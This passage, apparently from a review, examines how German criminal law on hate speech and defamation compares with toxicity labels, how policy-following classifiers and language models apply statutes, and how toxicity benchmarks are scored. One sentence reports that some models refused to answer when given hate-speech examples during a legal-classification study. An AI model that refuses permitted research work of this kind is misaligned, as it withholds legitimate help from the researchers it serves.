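Professional lawyers also reach inconsistent decisions. Hoven and Witting studied more than 300 German case files from 2016 to 2021 and found that prosecutors had closed many of them for reasons the researchers consider unconvincing. They also compared reported cases about hateful messages in police chat groups. An officer received a penalty order for posts in a group of 14, while prosecutors in Münster dropped a case about a group of 21 because they considered the group not public enough. A classifier trained on those outcomes would learn to treat the smaller group as more public than the larger one.

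### Illegal text without rude words

The overlap studies mostly started with texts already labelled toxic or hateful, so they can estimate how many toxic texts are illegal but provide little evidence about how many illegal texts are toxic. Zufall and colleagues included 250 tweets from the non-offensive part of an earlier dataset, and none was punishable. Because the sample is small, the true rate of punishable tweets among non-offensive ones could still be as high as about 1.2%.

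Even a much lower rate of illegality among non-toxic comments would matter, because most comments are not toxic. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 comments are toxic and that 0.9% of these, or 18, are illegal. If 0.1% of the other 98,000 were also illegal, that would add 98 more. A perfect toxicity classifier would then find only 18 of the 116 illegal comments, a recall of 16%. Nobody has measured the rate for non-toxic comments, so the 0.1% is an assumption, and the example shows only how much recall depends on it.

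Holocaust denial is the clearest case of an offence that needs no rude language. Under § 130(3), a person who publicly approves of, denies or plays down the Nazi genocide in a way suited to disturb the public peace can go to prison for up to five years. A calm essay with footnotes can meet that description. In *Verbreitung der Auschwitzlüge im Internet* (2000), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) considered the case of an Australian citizen who had put such material on a foreign server. The court held that German law applied if internet users in Germany could reach the material and it was suited to disturb the peace there.

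Some illegal texts make sense only to people who know the history behind them. German football fans have long used a song about building an underground railway to Auschwitz. The song contains no insult and doesn't name Jews. juraexamen.info's *OLG Hamm* reports the conviction of two Borussia Dortmund supporters who sang a version of it near Mainz fans in April 2014. The classifier that Zufall and colleagues trained on legal labels missed a version with the words "from Jerusalem to Auschwitz", so training on legal labels doesn't ensure that a classifier will detect such texts.

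People can also make an attack look harmless by avoiding the group's name. Zufall and colleagues found a median of 20 different expressions for each group in their dataset, and up to 135 for one group. Some sound flattering, such as "gold pieces" for people of colour. In one of Hoven and Witting's cases, a post told readers to look at "who is poisoning your wells", an accusation that antisemites have made against Jews for centuries. Prosecutors closed the case partly because the post didn't name Jews, but Hoven and Witting argue that an informed reader would have recognised the reference. If they are right, the prosecutors made the same mistake as a classifier that relies on explicit words.

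Images can also change the meaning of text. During the pandemic, opponents of vaccination rules displayed yellow stars like those the Nazis forced Jews to wear, but with the word "ungeimpft" (unvaccinated). A text classifier would receive only that word. Displaying the star may be a criminal trivialisation of the Holocaust, but Schwarz (2024), in *Ungeimpft-Stern als Herausforderung für die Justiz*, describes how courts have struggled to decide whether it is suited to disturb the public peace.

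A polite essay arguing that members of some religion should lose the vote, the earlier example of hate speech that isn't toxic, might also be illegal in Germany. § 130(1) covers calls for "arbitrary measures" as well as violence. A court would have to decide whether taking away the vote was such a measure, whether the essay was suited to disturb the peace, and whether free expression protected it.

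### Criminal law as a standard for language models

Legal rules have a legitimacy that most toxicity definitions lack, because judges and legislators have debated them in public, whereas research teams often choose filters with little explanation. In *Pile of Law*, Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers who filter training data should learn from legal rules instead of inventing their own. They propose the law as a minimum standard, and say its rules are neither optimal nor the same everywhere.

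Henderson and colleagues base their advice on toxicity mainly on professional rules for lawyers and judges, not on criminal law. These rules forbid a lawyer from using a racist slur against someone, but a judge may quote the slur as evidence in a discrimination case. Applying this distinction would avoid many of the false alarms that word lists produce, but it would also miss much prejudice. Henderson and colleagues note that legal norms tolerate speech influenced by implicit bias, and some lawyers feel obliged to use stereotypes when these help a client.

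The law is too lenient to be the only standard for a model's language. Criminal law is narrow because a conviction can send someone to prison. In its decision, the Council of the European Union applied criminal law only to "particularly serious forms" of racism and xenophobia. A developer who trains a chatbot not to insult its users doesn't punish anyone, so the developer needs a much weaker reason to act than a state does. A chatbot that began every reply with "You are an idiot" would comply with the EU rule on incitement, but hardly anyone would find its language acceptable.

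The legal standard is also hard to apply literally, even as a minimum. Courts ask what a person intended, and no court has a settled way to establish the intent of a language model. A reply to one user is also not public unless somebody publishes it. If an evaluator insisted on every legal element, almost none of a model's outputs would count as punishable, however extreme they were. In practice, an evaluator has to ask whether a text would be an offence if a person published it with the required intent. This is a reasonable question, but it assumes intent and publication, so a "yes" is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

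Comparing labels with the law also requires choosing which country's law to use. A model used worldwide could follow the strictest law on each subject, but that would let one country's legislature limit what people elsewhere can read. A minimum based only on the First Amendment would exclude very little. Zufall and colleagues suggest detecting groups separately from conduct, so that users can change the list of protected groups for each legal system. This handles differences between lists, but differences in the meaning of incitement or public peace need their own rules and examples.

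Laws also change. Hoven and Witting want § 130(1) to drop the public-peace requirement and to name disability, sexual orientation and gender identity as protected characteristics. If the German parliament adopted their proposal, some existing labels would become wrong even though the texts had not changed. Anyone who tests a language model against the law therefore needs to state which version of the law the test applies.

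Toxicity and legality can still be useful measures of the same model if an evaluator reports them separately. As Berezin and colleagues observe, a statement can be legally protected, forbidden by a platform, and toxic in one dataset but not in another, without anyone responsible being inconsistent. Suppose that 40 of a model's 1,000 outputs are toxic and that, as in the Civil Comments sample, 2.4% of the toxic ones break a legal or platform rule, which gives about one expected violation. Reducing the toxic outputs from 40 to 10 would clearly improve the model's tone, but 1,000 outputs would contain too few violations to show whether the model had become less likely to produce illegal text.

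## Asking a model to apply a statute or a written policy

Perspective learned one definition of toxicity from its raters, so changing the definition meant collecting new labels and retraining the classifier. A policy-following classifier avoids this. It is a language model that receives a written rule along with a text and judges whether the text breaks the rule. In principle, the same model could apply a forum's house rules to one comment and § 130 of the German Criminal Code to the next.

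### Supplying the rule as text

*CourtGuard* (2026) includes a policy written for gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that OpenAI released in 2025 to apply written policies. For each subject, the policy lists violating content, labeled 1, and allowed content, labeled 0. Under "specialized advice", for example, calling a dangerous activity safe without mentioning the risks is a violation, while general information with a clear disclaimer is allowed.

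If a forum's policy bans swearing, the model should label "The fucking train is late again" as 1, a violation. If the forum then edits the policy to allow swearing that isn't aimed at a person, the model should label the same sentence as 0, and nobody has to relabel any comments.

Many models that check chatbot conversations are less flexible than this. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma as trained on fixed lists of risks. Llama Guard's users can exclude some of its 14 categories, but *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that structural changes to the list require retraining. Models designed for custom rules include gpt-oss-safeguard, Shieldstral and DynaGuard (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025). *RePolicy* (2026) also lists IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1, which judges safety by criteria the user supplies.

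### How well models follow an unfamiliar rule

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested models on the policy of Bluesky, a social network. Two of the researchers labelled each of 4,000 posts, including any images, and a third settled disagreements. The table shows results for 1,000 randomly chosen posts, of which 2.7% broke the policy.

| Model | Policy supplied | Posts flagged | Precision | Recall |
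|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own categories | 11.5% | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 7.5% | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4, its general-purpose base model | Bluesky's | 6.7% | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 34.2% | 0.07 | 0.96 |
| Mistral, its general-purpose base model | Bluesky's | 9.7% | 0.22 | 0.88 |

Llama Guard became more accurate when it received Bluesky's policy, but the general-purpose model did much better with the same text. This suggests that training on a fixed list made Llama Guard harder to adapt to a different policy. Shieldstral was trained to accept different policies, yet it flagged a third of all posts. The recall figures are rough because the sample contained only about 27 violations.

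Detailed instructions helped the general-purpose models. When they received only the names and short descriptions of Bluesky's labels, they flagged far more posts than the researchers did. Adding rules and exceptions for each label roughly halved the share they flagged. Bluesky does not publish its human moderators' rules, so the researchers used those of Hive, whose software assigns some of Bluesky's labels. Google's Gemini 3.5 did best, with a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67. Bluesky's own moderation system made no false alarms in this sample but caught only 12% of the violations.

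*SafePro* (2026), a test of AI agents doing professional work, reports a similar result. Given a custom policy, gpt-oss-safeguard recognised unsafe instructions far more accurately than a model with predefined categories, but general-purpose models acting as judges were much more accurate than either.

Zhang and colleagues used a stricter test, in which a model had to name every rule that a chatbot conversation broke. They paired each of 1,000 conversations with three policies. The simplest policy had about 16 independent rules. The second added exceptions and conditions, for a total of about 29. The hardest had about 33 rules built on invented concepts, so a model could not rely on what it had learned about safety in training. The table shows how often each model named exactly the right set of rules.

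| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B), whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B), one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard (8B), one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

These scores are lower than the accuracy of the individual judgements. A model that judged each rule correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right in 52% of cases and all 29 right in 31%. Most of GPT-5.5's drop between the first two columns could therefore come from the longer list alone. With 33 rules, the same accuracy would give 26%, twice GPT-5.5's score, so the invented concepts did make its judgements less accurate.

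gpt-oss-safeguard almost never handled a whole policy with exceptions correctly, but its performance recovered when it judged one rule at a time and received only the relevant context. This suggests a practical remedy, though it takes more computation because the model has to reread the conversation for each rule.

DynaGuard's low scores show why a classifier needs testing on the policy it will enforce. Hoover and colleagues report that DynaGuard is competitive with leading reasoning models on custom rules, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the rules tested included "Never use emojis", which is much easier to check than most safety rules.

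GPT-5.5 also sometimes mistook a statement that the chatbot had only quoted or denied for the chatbot's own view, much as Perspective labelled counterspeech hateful. But some apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and a majority vote of three models decided which rules each conversation had broken. Human experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they checked, but even a few wrong labels would prevent a perfect model from scoring 100%.

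*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found the same problem with images: existing models often recognised risky ones but did not reliably change their verdicts when the policy changed.

### Incitement to hatred under German law

A statute is harder to apply than most platform policies because much of its meaning comes from court decisions. Ludwig and colleagues asked four language models from 2024 whether about 150 invented posts were punishable under § 130(1), which covers incitement to hatred. Some prompts gave only the provision's number, while others included its text. The most detailed prompts split the decision into questions about the target and the conduct, with definitions and examples from case law.

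The best combination of model and prompt reached a kappa of 0.41 with the expert labels, compared with 0.79 among the experts and 0.48 for laypeople using yes-or-no questions. Of the 40 combinations, 15 scored 0.10 or less. The models could often recognise a call for violence, but the two models examined in detail never scored above 0.05 on whether a post incited hatred, which is also the question human raters disagree about most.

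To test whether the models were consistent, the team also asked them whether the constitutional right to free speech covered each post. They counted it as a contradiction if a model labelled a post both protected and punishable, or neither. When the prompts gave only the numbers of the provisions, Cohere's Command R+ gave contradictory answers on 60% of the posts and Alibaba's Qwen 2 on 27%. These rates may be somewhat too high, because "neither" can be a consistent answer. A post might lose its protection because it is a criminal insult under § 185, without inciting hatred.

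A more revealing test replaced § 130 in the prompt with provisions that were irrelevant or did not exist. A model that understood the question should have answered "no" every time, giving a kappa of about 0 with the expert labels for § 130. Instead, Command R+ scored 0.41 when asked about § 1000, which does not exist, and 0.52 for § 123, which covers trespass. It scored only 0.32 for § 130 itself. The section number evidently made little difference to how the model judged the posts.

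Including the text of the provision fixed most of this for Command R+. Its kappa fell to between 0.03 and 0.07 for irrelevant provisions and stayed at 0.32 for § 130. Qwen 2's kappa was still between 0.16 and 0.34 for irrelevant provisions. Users of a policy-following classifier can run the same check by substituting an unrelated rule and counting how many verdicts stay the same.

Von Cossel compared three methods of applying § 130(1), using six newer models. A plain prompt named the provision and asked for a yes-or-no answer. A long prompt added the statute, definitions and instructions to work through each element. In the third method, called Rulemapping, the model answered a separate question about each element, and an ordinary program combined the answers using a fixed logic tree, like the formula for § 130(1) in the previous section.

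The posts came from the dataset by Zufall and colleagues. Von Cossel used the 868 posts on which both lay raters agreed, and the reported results imply that about 80 of these were punishable. Each cell in the table shows precision, then recall.

| Model | Plain prompt | Long prompt | Logic tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.35 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.69 | 0.86 / 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.37 / 0.91 | 0.34 / 0.99 | 0.83 / 0.84 |
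| o1 | 0.34 / 1.00 | 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.28 / 1.00 | 0.37 / 0.93 | 0.48 / 0.91 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.34 / 0.95 | 0.37 / 0.94 | 0.75 / 0.50 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.33 / 0.97 | 0.29 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 0.14 |

With the plain prompt, OpenAI's o1 flagged all of the roughly 80 punishable posts and about 155 others. With the logic tree, it flagged about 66 of the punishable posts and about 16 others.

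The tree reduces false alarms because it labels a post punishable only if every required element is present. If a model wrongly marks each of three elements as present in 40% of lawful posts, and these errors are independent, it marks all three in 6%. The same rule also causes misses. A model that correctly marks each element in 90% of punishable posts marks all three in 73%, again assuming independence. GPT-5 mini, which marked elements as present especially rarely, missed 86% of punishable posts.

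The figures for the tree warrant caution. Von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group, which sells the method, and ran the tests on its commercial software. The labels also come from laypeople and, unlike the tree, leave out the public-peace requirement, so a model that followed the tree correctly would be marked wrong on the post about "German potatoes".

For a separate comparison, a legal expert labelled 102 posts and judged nine of them punishable. With the tree, GPT-4o caught eight of the nine and made five false alarms, for a precision of 0.62. With the long prompt, it caught all nine but made 22 false alarms. Mistral Large's precision with the tree was 0.53, well below its 0.86 on the lay labels. The tree kept its advantage, but nine cases are too few to measure its recall. The 95% confidence interval for eight out of nine runs from about 57% to 98%.

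Precision would also be far lower on ordinary traffic. On the 868 posts, o1 wrongly flagged about 2% of lawful posts with the tree and 20% with the plain prompt. If 100 of 100,000 posts were punishable and these error rates held, the tree would flag about 2,100 posts, of which 82 (4%) would be punishable. The plain prompt would catch all 100 but flag almost 20,000 posts. The real figures could be better, because everyday posts are probably easier to judge than those in the dataset, many of which are abusive.

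### Defamation in GermEval 2026

GermEval is a series of public competitions in which teams test programs on the same German texts. One task in 2026 was to identify tweets that met the legal standard for insult or defamation under §§ 185–187 of the German Criminal Code. The tweets came from a right-wing extremist network, and about 13% of the 3,263 labelled tweets were classed as criminal using six yes-or-no questions.

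In *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026) tried many prompts with four models whose weights anyone can download. The table shows the best set-up for each model.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Criminal tweets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.45 | 0.74 | 26% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.34 | 0.62 | 38% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.34 | 0.43 | 57% |
| EuroLLM 22B | 0.18 | 0.74 | 26% |

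The models flagged too many tweets and still missed many criminal ones. Of 1,000 such tweets, about 127 would be criminal. The best model, Gemma 4 26B, would catch 94 of them, miss 33, and wrongly flag about 117 others.

Gnadt and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They report its results as macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for each class and averages the two scores. When the prompt gave only the numbers and titles of the provisions, GPT-5.5 scored 0.440, below the roughly 0.47 that a program that never flagged anything would have scored. With the six questions asked separately and similar labelled tweets as examples, it scored 0.716, slightly below Gemma 4 26B's best score of 0.733. The team had turned off the models' extended reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how well GPT-5.5 would do with it on.

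*Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) reports that training on the labelled tweets beat prompting for every model tested, on all four of the competition's tasks. The team's winning system had nine trained classifiers vote on each tweet and reached a macro-F1 of 0.83. But a trained classifier loses the main advantage of a written rule, since a change in the law could require new labels and more training. The labelled tweets also all came from one network, so the result may not hold for other texts.

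Whether a factual claim is defamatory can depend on whether it is true, which nobody can establish from the tweet alone. The labelling scheme does not cover that question, and when Gnadt and colleagues labelled the individual steps themselves, they treated undecided cases as not punishable.

### Judging offensiveness instead of legality

The German studies point to a common failure, in which a model asked whether a post is illegal responds partly to how offensive it is. Von Cossel calls this "scope drift". In one example, models flagged posts about Holocaust denial under § 130(1), although the specific ban is in § 130(3). Sometimes they did so merely because a post mentioned Holocaust denial. Von Cossel attributes the drift to training data in which hateful language is far more common than examples of legal reasoning. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it.

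High rates of false alarms are weak evidence for scope drift by themselves, because a model might apply the right legal standard but with too low a threshold. Ludwig and colleagues' test with irrelevant provisions gives more direct evidence, since a low threshold for incitement cannot explain why a model labels hateful posts as relevant to trespass. The models they tested are now old, and nobody has published the same test on the newest ones.

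The studies disagree about whether more legal detail helps. For two of Ludwig and colleagues' four models, naming § 130 worked better than any prompt that included its text or broke it into steps, and for a third, it worked at least as well. Von Cossel's long prompt was no more reliable than the plain one, but the logic tree, which used similar legal material, was much more precise. Gnadt and colleagues found that detail usually helped. Average macro-F1 across their four open models rose from 0.53 with titles alone to 0.59 with separate questions.

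Some of the conflict probably comes from differences between the texts. Ludwig and colleagues used invented posts that resembled real hate speech, so a model could do fairly well by flagging whatever sounded most hateful. A detailed prompt would disrupt that shortcut without necessarily enabling the model to apply the law. In the GermEval data, lawful and criminal tweets came from the same extremist network and often sounded alike, so the shortcut was less useful and the legal questions could help more.

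Splitting a rule into questions can increase or reduce false alarms, depending on whether "or" or "and" joins the answers. Ludwig and colleagues' step-by-step method treated a post as punishable if it targeted a protected group and involved any of five kinds of conduct. If a model wrongly detects each kind in 10% of lawful posts, and these errors are independent, it detects at least one kind in 41% of those posts. Von Cossel's tree also required a risk to public peace, which gave the model another chance to clear a lawful post.

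The studies also used different offences and models, and most of Gnadt and colleagues' prompts included eight labelled examples. When Ludwig and colleagues added examples of hate speech, some models refused to answer. No study varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects remain unknown. A developer therefore has to compare short, long and step-by-step versions of a rule on labelled texts like those the model will judge.

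Von Cossel recommends using models to select posts for human review, as do Gnadt and colleagues. Human review makes false alarms less harmful, but reviewers may defer to the model. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), 450 people reported illegal posts in a simulated feed and chose the German provision that each one broke. An AI gave some people a single suggestion with a reason, and gave others arguments for and against several provisions. When the AI was wrong, the second group chose the right provision more often. A single suggestion saved time when it was correct, but it did not improve the reasons people gave for their reports. The participants were ordinary users, and trained moderators might be harder to mislead.

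### Meta's move to AI enforcement

Meta is applying language models to a much longer rulebook than the ones in these tests. Majumdar and colleagues counted 26,298 words in its content policy, compared with 3,014 in Bluesky's. In March 2026 Meta said it was introducing "more advanced AI systems" to enforce its rules. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of the company's content review by June. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, explains that the 90% is the share of review work on certain types of content that Meta plans to hand to AI by the end of the year.

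Several unnamed employees told the Guardian in November that the change was causing mistakes. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026), they said the systems struggled with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. Heer's *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (2026) quotes the Guardian's description of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. One employee said it had become much harder for users to reach someone who could correct a mistake.

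Meta replied that its latest tests showed the new systems making "13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. It added that the systems found 10% more actual violations and that users could appeal. The statement gives no underlying error rates or results by language and does not explain how Meta decided what counted as a mistake.

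Meta's figure and its employees' complaints could both be accurate. Suppose human reviewers make mistakes in 10% of decisions in every language, and 80% of decisions concern English posts. If AI lowers the error rate to 7% in English but raises it to 15.5% in other languages, the overall rate falls by 13%, to 8.7%, even though users who write in other languages face 55% more mistakes.

The number of mistakes can also grow while the error rate falls. If human reviewers made 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, AI with a 13% lower error rate would make 87. If AI made 2,000 decisions because it works faster, it would make 174 mistakes. One employee raised this concern about scale with the Guardian. A model that misreads an expression may repeat the mistake on every post that contains it, whereas a group of human reviewers would probably disagree about some of those posts.

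The employees' accounts can't show how common these problems are, because staff are more likely to hear about decisions that went wrong. An independent test would need random samples of both removed posts and posts left online in each major language. Reviewers would then judge the posts without knowing whether a person or a model had made the original decision.

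## Turning classifier scores into a benchmark for language models

Developers who compare language models need one or two figures that summarise thousands of outputs, rather than the decision on each text that moderators need. Many toxicity benchmarks calculate those figures with some version of the procedure in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), by Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues. Several choices in that procedure, such as how many outputs to sample per prompt, can change the result as much as switching models can.

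### The RealToxicityPrompts procedure

Gehman and colleagues collected English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and scored them with Perspective. They sampled 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, so half of the 100,000 sentences scored 0.5 or higher. They cut each sentence in two and kept the first half as a prompt. The prompts average about 12 tokens (the words and parts of words that a language model processes). About 22,000 prompts scored 0.5 or higher by themselves, and the team called these toxic.

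Testing a model takes four steps:

1. Give the model a prompt and let it continue the text for up to 20 tokens.
2. Repeat this until there are 25 continuations of the same prompt. They differ because the model chooses each token partly at random.
3. Score each continuation with Perspective, leaving out the prompt.
4. Combine the scores into two metrics, separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts.

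If there are N prompts with k continuations each, and sᵢⱼ is the score of continuation j of prompt i, the metrics are:

expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

toxicity probability = (1/N) Σᵢ [maxⱼ sᵢⱼ ≥ 0.5]

The square brackets equal 1 if the condition inside them is true and 0 otherwise. The first metric is the average of each prompt's highest score, and the second is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

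For example, suppose a model's three continuations of one prompt score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and its continuations of a second prompt score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The expected maximum toxicity is (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6, and the toxicity probability is 50%, but one continuation in six is toxic (17%), and the average score is 0.28. Later benchmarks have used each of these four measures.

GPT-3 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.52 and a toxicity probability of 50% on non-toxic prompts. On toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 87%. The other four models that Gehman and colleagues tested had toxicity probabilities of 44% to 60% on non-toxic prompts.

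The 50% figure is a poor guide to how often GPT-3 would respond offensively to ordinary text, because many of the "non-toxic" prompts came from toxic sentences. About 50,000 of the original sentences were toxic but only 22,000 of the prompts were, so more than a third of the non-toxic prompts must be the first halves of toxic sentences. Some of the non-toxic prompts that led every model to produce highly toxic text ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of".

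Three members of the team also judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of the documents and 80% of the outputs, and the correlation between their judgements and its scores was 0.83 for the documents and 0.65 for the outputs. Perspective was apparently less reliable on machine-written text, which is what the benchmark uses it to score.

### Why the number of continuations matters

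Suppose each continuation has a 3% chance of scoring 0.5 or higher. The chance that at least one of 25 does so is 1 − 0.97²⁵, or about 53%. The same model gets very different results with other sample sizes:

| Continuations per prompt | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 53% |
| 100 | 95% |

Expected maximum toxicity also rises with the number of samples. When GPT-2 generated text without a prompt, it was 0.44 for 25 outputs and 0.65 for 100.

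The problem affects one of the original paper's comparisons. Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations for most of the methods they tested for making GPT-2 less toxic, but only 10 for PPLM because it was very slow. PPLM had the lowest toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts, at 17%, compared with 23% for a version of GPT-2 given extra training on non-toxic text. If every prompt carried the same risk, PPLM's figure would have been 37% with 25 continuations. Prompts differ in risk, so the true increase would be smaller, but it could easily reverse the order.

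Toxicity probability also depends on how a model's toxic outputs are spread across prompts. The 53% figure assumes that every prompt carries a 3% risk. A model that always produced toxic text for 3% of prompts and never for the rest would produce the same number of toxic outputs, but its toxicity probability would be 3% however many continuations it generated per prompt.

Taking the highest of 25 scores also magnifies the effect of the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a classifier wrongly gives 1% of harmless continuations a score of 0.5 or higher, and that these errors are independent. A model that never wrote anything toxic would still have a toxicity probability of 22%.

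### What later benchmarks changed

Stanford's HELM, which tests many models on the same tasks, adopted the prompts and the classifier but changed the main metric. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) describes its first version. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta tested its own models on ToxiGen, the dataset of machine-written statements about minority groups. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the original procedure to 17 languages. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, replaces toxicity scores with judgements about whether replies break a written standard (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, *AILuminate*, 2025).

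| Benchmark | Prompts | Judge | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 100,000 half-sentences, 25 continuations each | Perspective | Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability |
| HELM | 1,000 of the same prompts, 5 continuations each | Perspective | Share of continuations that are toxic |
| ToxiGen, as used for Llama 2 | Statements about 13 groups | A classifier for hate speech | Share of toxic outputs for each group |
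| PolygloToxicityPrompts | 5,000 passages per language in the short version, 10 continuations each | Perspective | Average score |
| AILuminate | 12,000 published and 12,000 secret requests | Several language models combined | Grade from "Poor" to "Excellent" |

HELM's toxic fraction does not rise systematically with the number of continuations, which makes it easier to compare between studies than toxicity probability. HELM also scored models' outputs on realistic tasks and found very little toxicity. It used Perspective because researchers had already studied that classifier's limitations thoroughly. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* illustrates the metric with an example in which the only continuation marked toxic is the harmless phrase "son of an immigrant grocer."

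ToxiGen results vary widely between studies. According to *Llama 2*, the 34-billion-parameter base model gave toxic outputs for 14% to 30% of prompts, depending on the demographic group. The rate for the chat version was zero for 11 of the 13 groups and below 0.2% for the other two. But *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) found that 34% to 40% of replies to ToxiGen prompts from four newer chat models were toxic. The rate for one of them, Qwen2.5 7B, was 37%. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues, 2026) reported a rate of 0% for its predecessor, Qwen2 7B, on ToxiGen's hateful prompts. A new version is unlikely to be that much worse, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in prompts, sampling or scoring.

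Jain and colleagues prompted models with passages averaging about 400 tokens instead of half-sentences, and let them write up to 512 tokens. Perspective's 501-character limit, if it applied here, would have left most of a typical English prompt unscored. Length also affects comparisons between models. The team suspects that BLOOMZ-560M, a small model, had low toxicity partly because its continuations were short and poor, averaging 96 characters compared with 524 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

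The choice of metric can reverse a ranking, although the team says that its metrics showed similar trends and mostly reports the average score. In the languages with the most training data available, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest average toxicity of six multilingual models (0.197) but the lowest toxicity probability (26%). This can happen if a model's toxic outputs come from a few prompts, or if many of its scores fall just below 0.5.

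AILuminate covers twelve hazards, including hate. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* explains that half of the prompts are private, which makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass. Every grade except "Excellent", which requires violations in fewer than 0.1% of replies, is relative to a reference system. MLCommons awards "Good" to a system with 0.5 to 1.5 times as many violations as the reference, and "Very Good" to one with fewer than half as many. A model that breaks the standard in 0.6% of replies is therefore "Good" if the reference system does so in 1%, but "Very Good" if the reference system does so in 2%.

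### How results change when the model does not

Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly, often without telling users. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring the original prompts in February 2023. Of the 21,744 prompts that scored as toxic in 2020, about 10,000 no longer did, while 232 others had begun to. The team describes this as a 49% reduction, although the new total of 11,676 implies 46%. The number of full sentences scoring 0.75 or higher fell from 25,000 to about 5,200.

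A lab that compared a new model's 2023 score with a published score from 2020 could therefore have reported an improvement that came entirely from changes to Perspective. Scores could also change within months. One method for making GPT-2 less toxic had a published expected maximum toxicity of 0.332. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs a few months after the method's paper was accepted, the figure was 0.236.

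HELM was vulnerable because it added models over time without rescoring the earlier ones. Rescoring the outputs of all 37 models in April 2023 changed the toxic fraction for 13 of them and altered 24 positions in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place when its toxic fraction fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Microsoft's TNLGv2 7B dropped two places although its toxic fraction stayed at 9.6%.

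A difference of 1.7 percentage points can move a model 12 places only if many models have nearly the same score. With 1,000 prompts and five continuations each, a toxic fraction of 9% has a margin of error between 0.8 and 1.8 points, depending on how similar the continuations of each prompt are. Many rankings would therefore have been uncertain even if Perspective had never changed.

Many studies used new scores for outputs but 2020 labels for prompts. This creates another error because the old labels still class about 10,000 milder prompts as toxic, and these lead to fewer toxic continuations. When Pozzobon and colleagues updated the prompt labels as well, models looked more toxic, especially on toxic prompts.

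Gugg and colleagues kept the models fixed and changed the task. They gave five chat models 1,000 of the original prompts, about 220 of them toxic, and scored one reply to each prompt. They then asked the models to summarise each prompt instead. For a third test, GPT-4o rewrote the prompts in the language of another field, such as finance. The table shows what share of the replies to toxic prompts were toxic.

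| Model | Original task | Summary | Prompt rewritten for finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 5.9% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.2% | 18.1% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 5.9% | 24.4% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 0.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 7B Chat | 3.2% | 21.3% | 0% |

Llama 2 tied for the worst result on the original task but had the best result on summaries. The team treats the higher rates on summaries as a safety weakness. However, it instructed the models to capture the core of the input "without adding, omitting or rephrasing", so an accurate summary of an insult would often have to repeat it. Whether that is a failure depends on the use, since a moderator who asks for a summary of an abusive thread needs to know what the abuse was.

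Gugg and colleagues suggest that toxicity rates were lower on finance prompts because Perspective misses toxicity in technical language, but the models may also have replied more politely to more formal prompts. The study has no human ratings of the replies, which would distinguish between these explanations.

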